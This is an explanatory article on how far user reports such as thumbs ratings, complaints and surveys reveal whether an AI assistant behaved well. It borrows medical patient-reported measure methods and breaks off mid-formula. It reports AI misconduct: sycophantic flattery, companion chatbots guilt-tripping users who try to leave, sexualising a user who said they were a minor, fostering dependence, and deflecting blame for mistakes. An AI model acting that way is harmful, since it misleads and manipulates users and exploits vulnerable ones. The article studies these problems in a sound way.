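# User-reported experience as evidence about whether an AI assistant behaved well

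## What do users report about AI assistants, and what are the reports meant to show?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions, drafts text, gives advice and carries out tasks for a person who writes or speaks to it in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a statistical system that a company first trains to predict text and then trains further to hold useful conversations. People bring these assistants their homework, code, medical results, family quarrels and legal worries, so it matters how the assistant treats them.

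In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people accepted. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common worry was unreliability, such as invented facts and citations, which 26.7% of respondents raised. Loss of autonomy came up in 21.9% of interviews, excessive restriction in 11.7%, and sycophancy in 10.8%. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. The interviewer had asked how AI might develop in ways the person would not want, so many of these answers concern the future or AI in general, but others describe specific experiences. An employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince an assistant that it was wrong. An American came to think that Claude had reinforced a false picture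 of their family and should have been more critical. A student in Japan commented on whether they or Claude was drawing the line, then added that even this comment did not feel like their own opinion.

A *user report* is anything a user says or clicks about how an exchange with an assistant went. The assistant's *conduct* is what it said and did, as a reader of the full record could judge it. Developers who collect user reports usually hope to learn about conduct, and in particular whether the assistant is *aligned*. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines value alignment as behavior that fits what the system's users consider important. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, concede that definitions differ and describe alignment more broadly, as steering models towards human values so that they meet people's goals and do little harm.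 Users' opinions come close to settling whether an assistant is aligned in the first sense, but not in the second, because a user can be delighted with an assistant that harms them.

One reason to ask users about AI assistants, even though developers test their models before release, is that the tests represent real use poorly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, lists three weaknesses of most such tests: they cover too few situations, the situations are unrepresentative, and models can generally tell they are being tested. The paper proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. This is much closer to ordinary use, but no user receives the new reply, so nobody can report what it was like to receive it.

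Tests of a model can also show only so much about a product built on it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two medical advice systems built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other has instructions not to commit to an answer until it has the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two systems. Vishwarupe and colleagues also had coders examine eleven widely used alignment benchmarks. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, which is a large omission if the concern is that people are misled.

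Developers have come to similar conclusions from experience. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update within days of release. It conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use helps it spot problems. Anthropic says it conducts interviews because the only way to know how people feel about an assistant's output is to ask them.

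### Ways of reporting

The easiest report for a user to give is the *thumbs rating*, an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product that takes one click and no explanation. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features and found some way of giving feedback in 32. Almost all of these invited negative feedback, while invitations to give praise were rarer or less detailed. Many let users comment on a single reply, but few let them comment on a whole chat, so a user whom an assistant gradually led astray over many messages often has no direct way to report it.

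Frik and colleagues then watched 13 eBay customers try out a prototype feedback tool. The customers readily used the thumbs to mark a reply as helpful or unhelpful. When they had a more serious problem to report, such as a potentially harmful reply, some looked instead for a "report" option or a customer support link, or expected to tell the chatbot itself. The sample is small and comes from one company, but if other users do the same, thumbs ratings will underrepresent the conduct that worries people most.

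In a *side-by-side preference*, the product shows two replies to the same question and the user picks the better one. ChatGPT does this from time to time. The user has to read both replies and compare them, which is more work than a thumbs rating, and nothing ensures that the user does the work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, put the difficulty into a formula. Let *p* be the share of all people who would prefer reply A to reply B, and let η (eta) be the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone whose choices follow the general preference exactly. Then

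probability that the user picks A = ½ + η × (*p* − ½).

If users pick A 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive and A may be slightly better (*p* = 0.6, η = 1), or they may be barely reading when everyone who read carefully would choose A (*p* = 1, η = 0.2). The clicks fit both explanations equally well, so Cai and Li need outside information, such as a small set of expert comparisons, to tell which is right. They still think users are worth asking, because nobody is better placed to judge an answer than the person who had a reason to ask the question.

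A *survey* asks many users the same set questions. To answer, they have to remember one conversation or several weeks of them, understand each question as the researcher meant it, and turn an impression into a point on a scale. A *complaint* starts with the user, who must notice that something went wrong, attribute it to the assistant, find somewhere to send the complaint, and describe what happened. Complaints contain detail that a click can't, but they give little idea of how many other people had the same problem.

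*Interviews* take the most time and allow follow-up questions, which can change the answer. Anthropic's interviewer was a version of Claude that asked a fixed list of questions and then adapted its follow-ups. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families.

### From conduct to report

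All these kinds of report result from the same four steps: the assistant acts, the act affects the user, the user feels something about it, and the user says so.

Suppose a tenant who wants to move out early pastes her rental contract into an assistant and asks how much notice she must give. The contract requires two months, but the assistant tells her that one is enough. She gives one month's notice, and the landlord keeps a month's rent from her deposit. She feels misled, so she goes back to the conversation and clicks thumbs-down. The assistant's wrong answer led to her bad experience, and that experience led to her report, so a developer who took her click as a sign of bad conduct would be right.

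The inference can fail at the first step if the assistant never did what the user blames it for. Perhaps she pasted only the first two pages of the contract, the notice period was on the third, and the assistant warned her that the contract looked incomplete. Her loss and anger are real, but the assistant's conduct was fine.

The second link fails when bad conduct has no effect. The assistant gives the same wrong answer, but the tenant decides to stay, or a friend reads the contract and corrects her. The advice was just as bad, but she may never have cause to report it. Effects can also be too slow to notice in one conversation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that many of the risks of these systems, including loss of skill and emotional dependence, build up over long use. A tenant who hands every letter from her landlord to an assistant for three years may gradually lose the ability to read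 a contract on her own.

At the third link, the user's feeling may not match the assistant's effect. The tenant may lose her money but blame the landlord because the assistant was so clear and friendly. Or the assistant may correctly tell her that she owes two months' notice, and she feels brushed off because she had hoped to owe only one. Medicine offers some evidence that this mismatch can occur in both directions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) found that patients who used an AI agent to prepare for an appointment were more satisfied and more likely to feel well prepared than a control group. The researchers also had clinicians' judgments to compare, and they concluded that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality and that good clinical quality does not guarantee that patients feel helped.

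Most feelings never get past the fourth link. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns in total, and clicked a thumb on about 200 of those turns. That is 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. Ratings can also come too early. The tenant learns of the mistake weeks later, when the conversation is far down a list of old ones. If she rated the answer at all, she probably did so on the day she received it, when it seemed like good news, so the record might well show a thumbs-up for the reply that cost her a month's rent.

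A user might give a thumbs-down because the advice was bad, because a page was missing, or because the answer was true but unwelcome. The absence of a thumbs-down is compatible with almost anything. To infer from a report how the assistant behaved, someone has to check the steps between the behavior and the report.

### How reports enter training

Developers also use some reports to change the assistant. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Then they have it write replies to a prompt, score them, and adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Such a score is called a *reward signal*. OpenAI combines several, which cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

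People cannot score every reply by hand, so developers often train a second model to do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence. People rank or compare replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the developer then trains the assistant to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Side-by-side preferences can be used directly for this. Thumbs ratings can be used too. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 included a reward signal based on them, and OpenAI reasoned that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is often true. But if the tenant's early thumbs-up went into the same data, training would make the wrong answer about her notice period a little more likely.

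### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has relied on patients' reports for decades, and it separates two kinds of questionnaire. A *patient-reported outcome measure* (PROM) is a tested questionnaire in which patients state their own health or symptoms, with no one interpreting the answers for them. A *patient-reported experience measure* (PREM) asks how care was delivered, such as whether the patient was listened to. *What Are Patient-Reported Measures?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists pain, fatigue, mobility and depression as typical subjects for a PROM, and communication, courtesy, respect and access to care for a PREM. In *The role of patient-reported outcome measures*, Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues reviewed 627 registered trials of AI health technologies and found that 24% used a PROM, a PREM or a similar measure to judge the result.

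Questions about feeling misled or dismissed by an assistant belong mostly in a patient-reported experience measure (PREM), because they are about how someone else behaved towards the person answering. *Selecting and Implementing Patient-Reported Outcome and Experience Measures* (Bull, Teede and colleagues, 2022) includes respect, dignity, involvement in decisions, and transparent and honest communication among the things a PREM can cover. Much of that list would apply to AI assistants if "clinician" were changed to "assistant". A patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) would suit a question such as whether a person is lonelier after six months with a chatbot.

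Bull and colleagues also separate a PREM from a satisfaction survey. In a PREM, patients report what happened, often on a scale from "never" to "always", whereas in a satisfaction survey they give a verdict that depends on what they expected and whom they blame. The distinction matters a good deal for AI, where "Did the assistant tell you when it was unsure?" resembles a PREM question and a thumbs rating is a satisfaction survey with one question. Bull and colleagues call PREM answers objective, which seems too strong, since two patients can leave the same appointment with different ideas of whether the doctor was respectful. Such answers are still easier to check than "I was satisfied".

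Unlike a report of pain, a user's report about an AI assistant can be checked against other evidence. In its *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states that only the patient's own report can measure symptoms known only to the patient, such as the severity of pain or nausea. A doctor can see a patient wince but cannot see how much it hurts. In later guidance, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the FDA discourages measures in which another person answers as if they were the patient, and prefers that observers report only behavior they can see.

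A conversation with an assistant leaves a word-for-word record that others can read. In a *transcript audit*, people or models other than the user review that record against written criteria. An auditor who also has the tenant's contract can establish in a minute that the assistant gave the wrong notice period, whatever the tenant felt about the answer. Researchers who study pain have no such check on their patients' answers, because pain leaves no outside record. Even those who study patients' experience seldom have a full record of what the doctor said.

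The tenant's feelings are private, though her transcript may contain hints of them. *Reading Between the Lines* used such hints to estimate users' satisfaction from the tone of their next message. Its method could cover about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% for thumbs ratings. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that infer a person's state of mind from text are at best weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts. The transcript also only partly shows whether the tenant was misled. It records what the assistant told her, but she would have to be asked how she understood it and what she did about it after the conversation.

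## When does feeling misled, abandoned or diminished mean that the assistant did wrong?

A user who complains that an assistant misled her is claiming both that she feels misled and that the assistant did something it should not have done. The word "misled" covers both claims, so people can easily mistake the first for proof of the second.

To judge whether an assistant wronged a user who feels misled, abandoned or diminished, we need a definition of each wrong that does not mention the feeling. In this sense, an assistant does wrong when someone who had read the full record and knew the facts would conclude that it should have acted differently. Readers may disagree about that, especially about what an assistant owes people, but the disagreement is still about what the assistant did.

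### Misled

A user who feels misled thinks they believed something false because of what the assistant said. The assistant did wrong if it gave the user a false impression that a careful assistant would have avoided. It can do this by stating something untrue, leaving out something important, or sounding surer than the evidence allows. Intent isn't required, because the tenant who gave one month's notice lost her money whether or not the assistant had anything like a wish to deceive her.

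People can't feel misled about a belief they still hold. They feel well informed, so they are least likely to report being misled when the misleading has worked best. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, which covers delusions among ChatGPT users, opens with Micky Small, a 54-year-old in Los Angeles who went to the beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with a writer named Aven. A survey on her way there would probably have found a satisfied user, but she was "flipping out" when nobody arrived. Small found out because Aven never came, whereas someone with a false belief about medieval history may never have a reason to check it.

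A user can also feel misled when the assistant did nothing wrong. Suppose a man asks how long people take to recover from a knee operation, and the assistant answers correctly that most walk normally within six weeks, though some need several months. In week ten he is still limping, remembers only the six weeks, and feels misled. If the assistant had left out the people who need several months, his complaint would have been fair, even though everything it said would still have been true. An auditor therefore has to check what an answer implied as well as whether each sentence was accurate.

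People can also notice that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them without blaming the product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked at how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, reply when a user says goodbye. It found manipulative replies, such as guilt-tripping, in 37.4% of 1,000 test farewells across five commercial apps. In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a plain goodbye stayed another 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those whose chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing.

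The researchers then showed such exchanges to another 1,137 people and asked how likely they would be to quit the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 43 for the "one more thing" reply and 46 for a neutral goodbye, a difference small enough to be chance. The "one more thing" reply also didn't make people more inclined to criticize the app to others. When the chatbot instead grabbed the user's arm and forbade them to go, the average likelihood of quitting rose to 74. But when asked directly, people rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. These participants were reading about a conversation rather than having one, but the result suggests that asking users directly can reveal manipulation they would never complain about.

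### Abandoned

A user who feels abandoned feels that an assistant they relied on left when they needed it. The assistant did wrong if it withdrew help it owed the user, or withdrew it in a needlessly harmful way. For example, an assistant does wrong if it talks with a suicidal person for an hour, then ends the conversation with a stock sentence and doesn't mention anyone who could help.

A proper refusal can also make a user feel abandoned. A man whose girlfriend has just left him asks an assistant to help him track her phone. It declines and offers to talk about the breakup instead. He may well feel that the assistant has abandoned him too, but it was right not to help him track her.

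Rules meant to protect whole groups of users raise the same problem. When Character.AI, a companion app, restricted users under 18 to two hours a day and phased out their open-ended chats, many young users posted on forums about their panic and grief, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Some wrote that they were losing the only "person" who listens. Their distress counts against the policy and is a reason to phase it in gently, but it cannot settle whether teenagers are better off with the limits.

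Researchers have learned the most about this kind of grief from Replika, another companion app. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for everyone, without warning. Companions that had gone along with users' advances now answered "let's change the subject".

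De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and about 60 positive and 141 negative ones afterwards. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). The team found no comparable shift around the same date in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that software had labeled sad. Of these, 65 clearly expressed sadness, and 40 tied it to losing their Replika altogether.

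The team's surveys help explain why it upset people so much. In one, 101 users recruited from Reddit felt closer, on average, to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. Another 120 users rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn various losses. Losing Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand.

Forum posts cannot establish causes, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. Among 320 users, those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them scored 51 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. The score after the cold update was 39 when the company also offered to bring back the old companion.

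In a second experiment, with 302 users, some read that their companion had become better at understanding them and at staying on topic. They agreed that this was an improvement, yet they scored 21 for mourning, against 14 among users whose companion had not changed. In a third version, the more capable companion was also in love with over 600 other users, and the mourning score was 40. People can evidently mourn after an update they consider an improvement, so their grief is good evidence that the companion seems different to them but much weaker evidence that it treats them worse.

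Users have reacted similarly to changes in general-purpose assistants. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, describes a later study in which De Freitas's team compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two events: the Replika change and the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. Negative posts increased after the Replika change in both this study and the 2024 paper, but the size of the increase probably depends on how researchers sample and classify posts, because the daily counts in the 2024 paper imply that about a quarter of Replika posts were already negative before the change.

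OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users loved for its warmth, with GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o within days after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026 under the protesters' hashtag, #keep4o. The protesters' reasons included the relationships they had built through long use, but also doubts about whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

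Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and about 13% described dependence on it for work, with some overlap. One person had lost "my digital friend" and another a creative partner in a business. Lai also found language about rights and consent in about 15% of posts that made little or no mention of losing a choice, and in 52% of those that called the change "forced" or something similar. That last group contains only 31 posts, so the 52% is a rough estimate.

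None of these posts shows that an assistant abandoned anyone, because it was OpenAI that withdrew GPT-4o. Users do not always separate the assistant from the company, and *AI Gossip* (2025) notes that Replika users felt betrayed by both. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that such a relationship always has three parties, because the provider controls what the companion is. On that view, the natural question is whether OpenAI treated its customers fairly, and some of the evidence is how much notice it gave. It took GPT-4o away from most users in August 2025 with little or no transition, and gave about two weeks' notice the next time.

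The complaint that GPT-5 was "cold" does concern an assistant's conduct, but the posts are ambiguous evidence because the update reportedly made ChatGPT less sycophantic as well as colder. Some users may have been missing flattery that they were better off without. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to measure the difference between GPT generations instead of relying on what users wrote, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Some protesters made claims that are easier to check. One commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself, and anyone with the transcript could look for the contradictions.

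How abandoned users feel also depends on their own perceptions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of communities of companion users, found that reactions to an ending varied with how much agency users attributed to the companion, how final the loss seemed, and how human they took the companion to be. A company can therefore treat two users identically when it retires a model, and only one of them may feel abandoned.

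The people in these studies are also unusual. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and De Freitas told the Gazette that he expects Reddit users to react more strongly than average. In a US and UK survey reported in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), fewer than 10% of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and the share was no higher in any other age group.

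### Diminished

A user who feels diminished comes away from an exchange feeling less capable or less worthy. Two different wrongs can match that feeling. An assistant can treat the user with contempt or condescension, or it can actually make the user less capable by taking over thinking and deciding that the user needed to keep doing. Contempt usually hurts at once, whereas a user who is losing a skill often feels helped.

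Fair criticism hurts too. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for an honest opinion of the first chapter of her novel. It tells her that the dialogue is lively but nothing happens for nine pages, and that most literary agents would stop reading. She is crushed. If the criticism is accurate and is about her pages rather than her talent, the assistant did what she asked. Praise would have felt better but helped her less, and it would arguably have been more condescending, since it would have treated her as unable to cope with the truth.

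Some complaints of condescension can be settled by reading the transcript. One GPT-4o protester whom Lai quotes described GPT-5 as "consistently deflecting blame, ignoring user emotions". A transcript can show whether a model made a mistake and then denied it, though whether it ignored the user's emotions is partly a matter of taste.

Dependence is harder to see, because the user may have nothing to complain about. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and for managing one's feelings, which they consider harmless in itself. It becomes *overreliance* when it grows compulsive, crowds out other people, or reduces the user's autonomy, as when the user hands important judgments to the chatbot. In 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, behavior related to overreliance appeared in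 63.2%, and visible harm to the person or their relationships in 10.5%.

The gap may exist because much of the behavior is harmless, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that it did not necessarily lead to harm. But they could count only harm that showed up in the conversation, and a friendship that fades because someone stops phoning may leave no trace there. They therefore treat the behavior as a warning sign, which seems right.

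Users' praise does not rule out such harm. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021, and many praised the app for easing loneliness or helping with a mental health condition. Laestadius told Scientific American that having one's feelings validated at any hour carries "an incredible risk of dependency". HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts increasingly focused on their relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion, so this does not prove that Replika made anyone lonelier, but it does show that reports of being helped can occur alongside serious distress. Anthropic has compared users' ratings with signs of disempowerment in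 ordinary Claude conversations, and there too approval was poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Why users can be wrong about the cause

There is no point in arguing with the novelist if she says she feels crushed. But if she says the reason is that the assistant was arrogant, she could be mistaken, even if she is sincere and remembers the conversation perfectly.

The classic evidence is a study in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

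In another study, people watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these traits had made them dislike him, although the dislike came first. A user who dislikes an assistant's curt tone might similarly report in good faith that its answers were inaccurate.

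People can't reliably identify the passage that moved them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the scene's impact, but leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved readers were. If developers ask users to highlight the sentence that upset them, some users will probably pick the wrong one with confidence.

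Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions much as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause. In a further study that tested this, participants read a job applicant's file, judged her, and stated how far facts such as her looks had influenced each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone. Their guesses closely matched the participants' explanations, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The explanations also matched the facts' actual influence on judgments of intelligence (0.94), but not on how much participants liked the applicant (−0.31).

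This account also implies that people will often be right about why they feel as they do. Someone hit by a stranger knows why he dislikes the stranger. Reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and no other explanation competes with it. "It told me one month and my contract says two" meets those conditions, but "It made me feel stupid" may not, especially weeks later, since Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time. They also expected people to overlook the effects of things that did not happen, so a user who is uneasy because an assistant never asked about her situation will probably blame something it did say.

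The 1977 paper has had critics ever since. A reanalysis of the job applicant data found signs that people do have some access to the causes of their judgments, so "worthless" may be too harsh. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tested whether shoppers knew the psychological causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. That may well be a sound defense of introspection, but it does little to support a user's report that the assistant made her feel a certain way, because that report is a claim about a cause.

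### Is the feeling ever part of the wrong?

So far we have treated the feeling as evidence of a wrong that exists independently of it. For some wrongs, that looks like a mistake. False advice about a contract is false whatever anyone feels, but it is hard to see how anyone was humiliated if nobody feels humiliated. On this view, a user who says that an assistant humiliated her is describing part of the wrong itself, and an auditor who finds nothing objectionable in the transcript has missed that part.

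Whether a user feels humiliated does not settle whether the assistant wronged him. One user asks a basic question about fractions, and the assistant replies that most children could answer it. He laughs and does not feel humiliated, because people have talked to him like that all his life, but the reply was still contemptuous. Another user asks an assistant to correct the spelling in his job application. He feels deeply ashamed because the corrections remind him of school, but the assistant made them without comment and did nothing to humiliate him.

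Sexual messages are a better case for the opposing view. Some Replika users paid for them and grieved when they stopped, while others found them revolting. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined users' reviews of Replika, including 23 that complained about its role-play. The same words could be harassment in one adult's conversation and not in another's, depending on whether the user wanted them, so an auditor who ignored that would misjudge such cases.

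The user's feeling does not settle whether the chatbot did wrong. One reviewer wrote that the chatbot kept sexualizing them "even though I mention I am a minor". That would have been wrong even if the reviewer had enjoyed it. With an adult user, the answer depends largely on what the user had said and whether the chatbot heeded it, and the transcript shows both.

The opposing view is right that a user's feelings can change what the assistant ought to do next and can make a wrong more serious. If the man with the job application mentions that he is ashamed of his spelling, a joke about it becomes cruel, when otherwise it might only have been clumsy. Auditors should therefore treat what users say about their feelings during a conversation as part of the situation the assistant had to respond to, but they cannot conclude from a feeling alone that the assistant did wrong.

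### What a report is worth, and what silence is worth

Because feelings and wrongs come apart in both directions, a report changes the probability of a wrong without settling it. How much it changes depends on three quantities: the share *m* of conversations in which the assistant misleads the user, the share *s* of those that users report, and the share *f* of all other conversations that users report anyway. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

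probability that a reported conversation was misleading = *ms* / (*ms* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

A hypothetical assistant, A, misleads users in 2% of conversations. Users report 20% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. Another hypothetical assistant, B, misleads users in 4% of conversations, but its errors are harder to spot, perhaps because it writes more smoothly. Users report only 8% of those conversations and, as with A, 1% of the rest.

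| Per 10,000 conversations | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading conversations | 200 | 400 |
| Reports about these | 40 | 32 |
| Other conversations | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| Reports about these | 98 | 96 |
| All reports | 138 (1.38%) | 128 (1.28%) |
| Chance that a reported conversation was misleading | 29% | 25% |
| Chance that an unreported conversation was misleading | 1.6% | 3.7% |

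For assistant A, a report raises the probability that the conversation was misleading from 2% to 29%. This is a good reason to read the transcript, but no conclusion should be drawn before reading it, because 98 of the 138 reports, including the one from the man with the bad knee, concern conversations in which A misled nobody. If the user reports nothing, the probability falls only from 2% to 1.6%, because users fail to report 160 of the 200 misleading conversations.

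B misleads twice as many people but draws fewer reports, so a company that chose between the two assistants by counting complaints would pick B. This happens whenever users report less than 10.5% of B's misleading conversations. Collecting more reports would not help, because it would only measure the same two rates more precisely. The company would need to know how often users miss each assistant's errors, which requires auditing conversations that nobody complained about.

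## How does medicine test a questionnaire about patients' experience?

A company can infer little from counting complaints, so it might write a questionnaire instead. It would then have to show that users' answers mean what it takes them to mean. Medical researchers have a routine for this. They interview patients, draft questions, watch people try to answer them, and only then collect enough answers to run statistics. They developed it mainly for questionnaires about patients' health (PROMs), but most of it also applies to questionnaires about their care (PREMs).

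Most of the rules come from two organizations, COSMIN and the FDA. COSMIN (Consensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement Instruments), led by researchers in Amsterdam, publishes standards for judging PROMs. The FDA decides whether a drug company may cite patients' answers on a medicine's label. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) describes the evidence the FDA expects. The agency has since expanded on it in a series of four guidance documents, the third of which became final in October 2025.

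COSMIN built its standards through Delphi studies, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, see one another's anonymous answers and arguments, and revise the proposals until enough of them agree. Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee updated the standards in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (2024), mainly by discussion among themselves, because they lacked both empirical evidence and the resources for a formal study. COSMIN's pass marks are therefore conventions that experts find reasonable. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.71 passes and one with 0.69 fails, although they are almost equally reliable.

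The SF-36, a 36-question survey of general health, can illustrate each step. Elsener, Kerry and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *A COSMIN systematic review of generic patient-reported outcome measures in Switzerland*, found at least 250 Swiss studies that used some version of it. Thirty-five of its questions form eight scales, including physical functioning, bodily pain and vitality. The remaining question asks how the patient's health compares with a year ago.

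### Content validity

Developers first decide which patients the questionnaire is for and what it should measure, which researchers call the *construct*. A questionnaire has *content validity* if its questions are relevant to the construct, cover all of it, and mean to patients what the developers intended.

Developers find out what belongs in the questionnaire by holding open-ended interviews or group discussions with patients, and they may also consult clinicians and earlier research. They continue until new interviews stop producing new information, which is called *saturation*. The FDA does not specify how many patients this takes. It cares more about the quality of the interviews and whether the patients are as varied as the people who will later fill in the questionnaire.

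Developers then draft questions, if possible in patients' own words. Sensible-looking questions can easily go wrong, as the FDA's drafting advice shows, and the SF-36, which is older than the advice, doesn't always follow it. The FDA prefers to ask whether patients did something rather than whether they could, because people may say they can do things that they never try. The SF-36 includes questions about whether health limits the patient in various activities. The FDA also warns against questions that cover two things at once, but one SF-36 question is about "bathing or dressing yourself". A woman who dresses easily but can't climb into a bath can't answer it accurately. The FDA is also wary of asking patients to compare their present state with an earlier one, because how they feel today affects what they remember. The SF-36 question about last year requires such a comparison, although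 the answer doesn't count towards any of the eight scales.

The developers then hold *cognitive interviews*, in which patients say aloud how they understand each question and arrive at an answer. Suppose an 81-year-old reads the SF-36 question about "vigorous activities, such as running". He says he hasn't run for forty years because of his age, not his health, so he ticks "not limited at all". A marathon runner would tick the same box, so the developers couldn't have learned from the completed form how he understood the question.

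The FDA's 2025 guidance asks developers to write down the intended meaning of every question, instruction and answer option before these interviews, so they can compare it with what patients understood. The interviews should include people who struggle with reading or numbers. Developers then reword or delete the questions that failed and test again. Elsener and colleagues drew on a German study of this kind, in which hospital patients with an average age of 81 thought aloud while answering the SF-36 and two other questionnaires.

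*COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) reports a Delphi study of 159 experts from 21 countries on what counts as good content validity. The study produced ten criteria: five for relevance, four for whether patients understand the questionnaire, and one for whether it leaves out anything important. Under COSMIN, professionals can help judge whether questions are relevant or something is missing, but only patients judge whether the questions are understandable.

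COSMIN puts content validity first because mistakes in the content affect everything that follows. Irrelevant questions add noise. If an important topic is missing, patients can get better or worse in that respect without their scores changing. Later tests may not expose the gap, because they use only the answers to the questions that were included. The FDA likewise holds that good results on other tests cannot make up for poor content validity. If there is high-quality evidence that a PROM's content is inadequate, Mokkink and colleagues advise reviewers not to recommend it and to skip the other tests.

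Researchers still often neglect this step. Mokkink and colleagues cite a review that found 116 PROMs for quality of life in people with diabetes. Of the 54 written specifically for diabetes, only 27% had sufficient content validity. *Assessing content validity* (Chambers, Lahuerta-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports that many studies describe this work badly or not at all, and that some review teams skip it because it takes so long.

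In one of their examples, a team adapted a fatigue questionnaire for people with spinal cord injuries. After feedback from three patients and two doctors, the team deleted three questions, including one about weak muscles, and added three others. The changes may well have been improvements, but Chambers and colleagues recommend rating the work "inadequate", the lowest grade, because the team did not explain how it had collected the feedback.

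### Structural validity and internal consistency

Once the questions make sense to patients, developers give them to a large sample and examine how the answers relate to each other. The SF-36, for example, adds up ten answers to produce a physical functioning score, which is reasonable only if all ten largely reflect the same thing.

Developers test this with *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain why some answers tend to go together. In the simplest version, each patient has some level of physical functioning, which nobody can observe directly, and the patient's answer to question *j* is

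answer = τ*ⱼ* + λ*ⱼ* × level + error.

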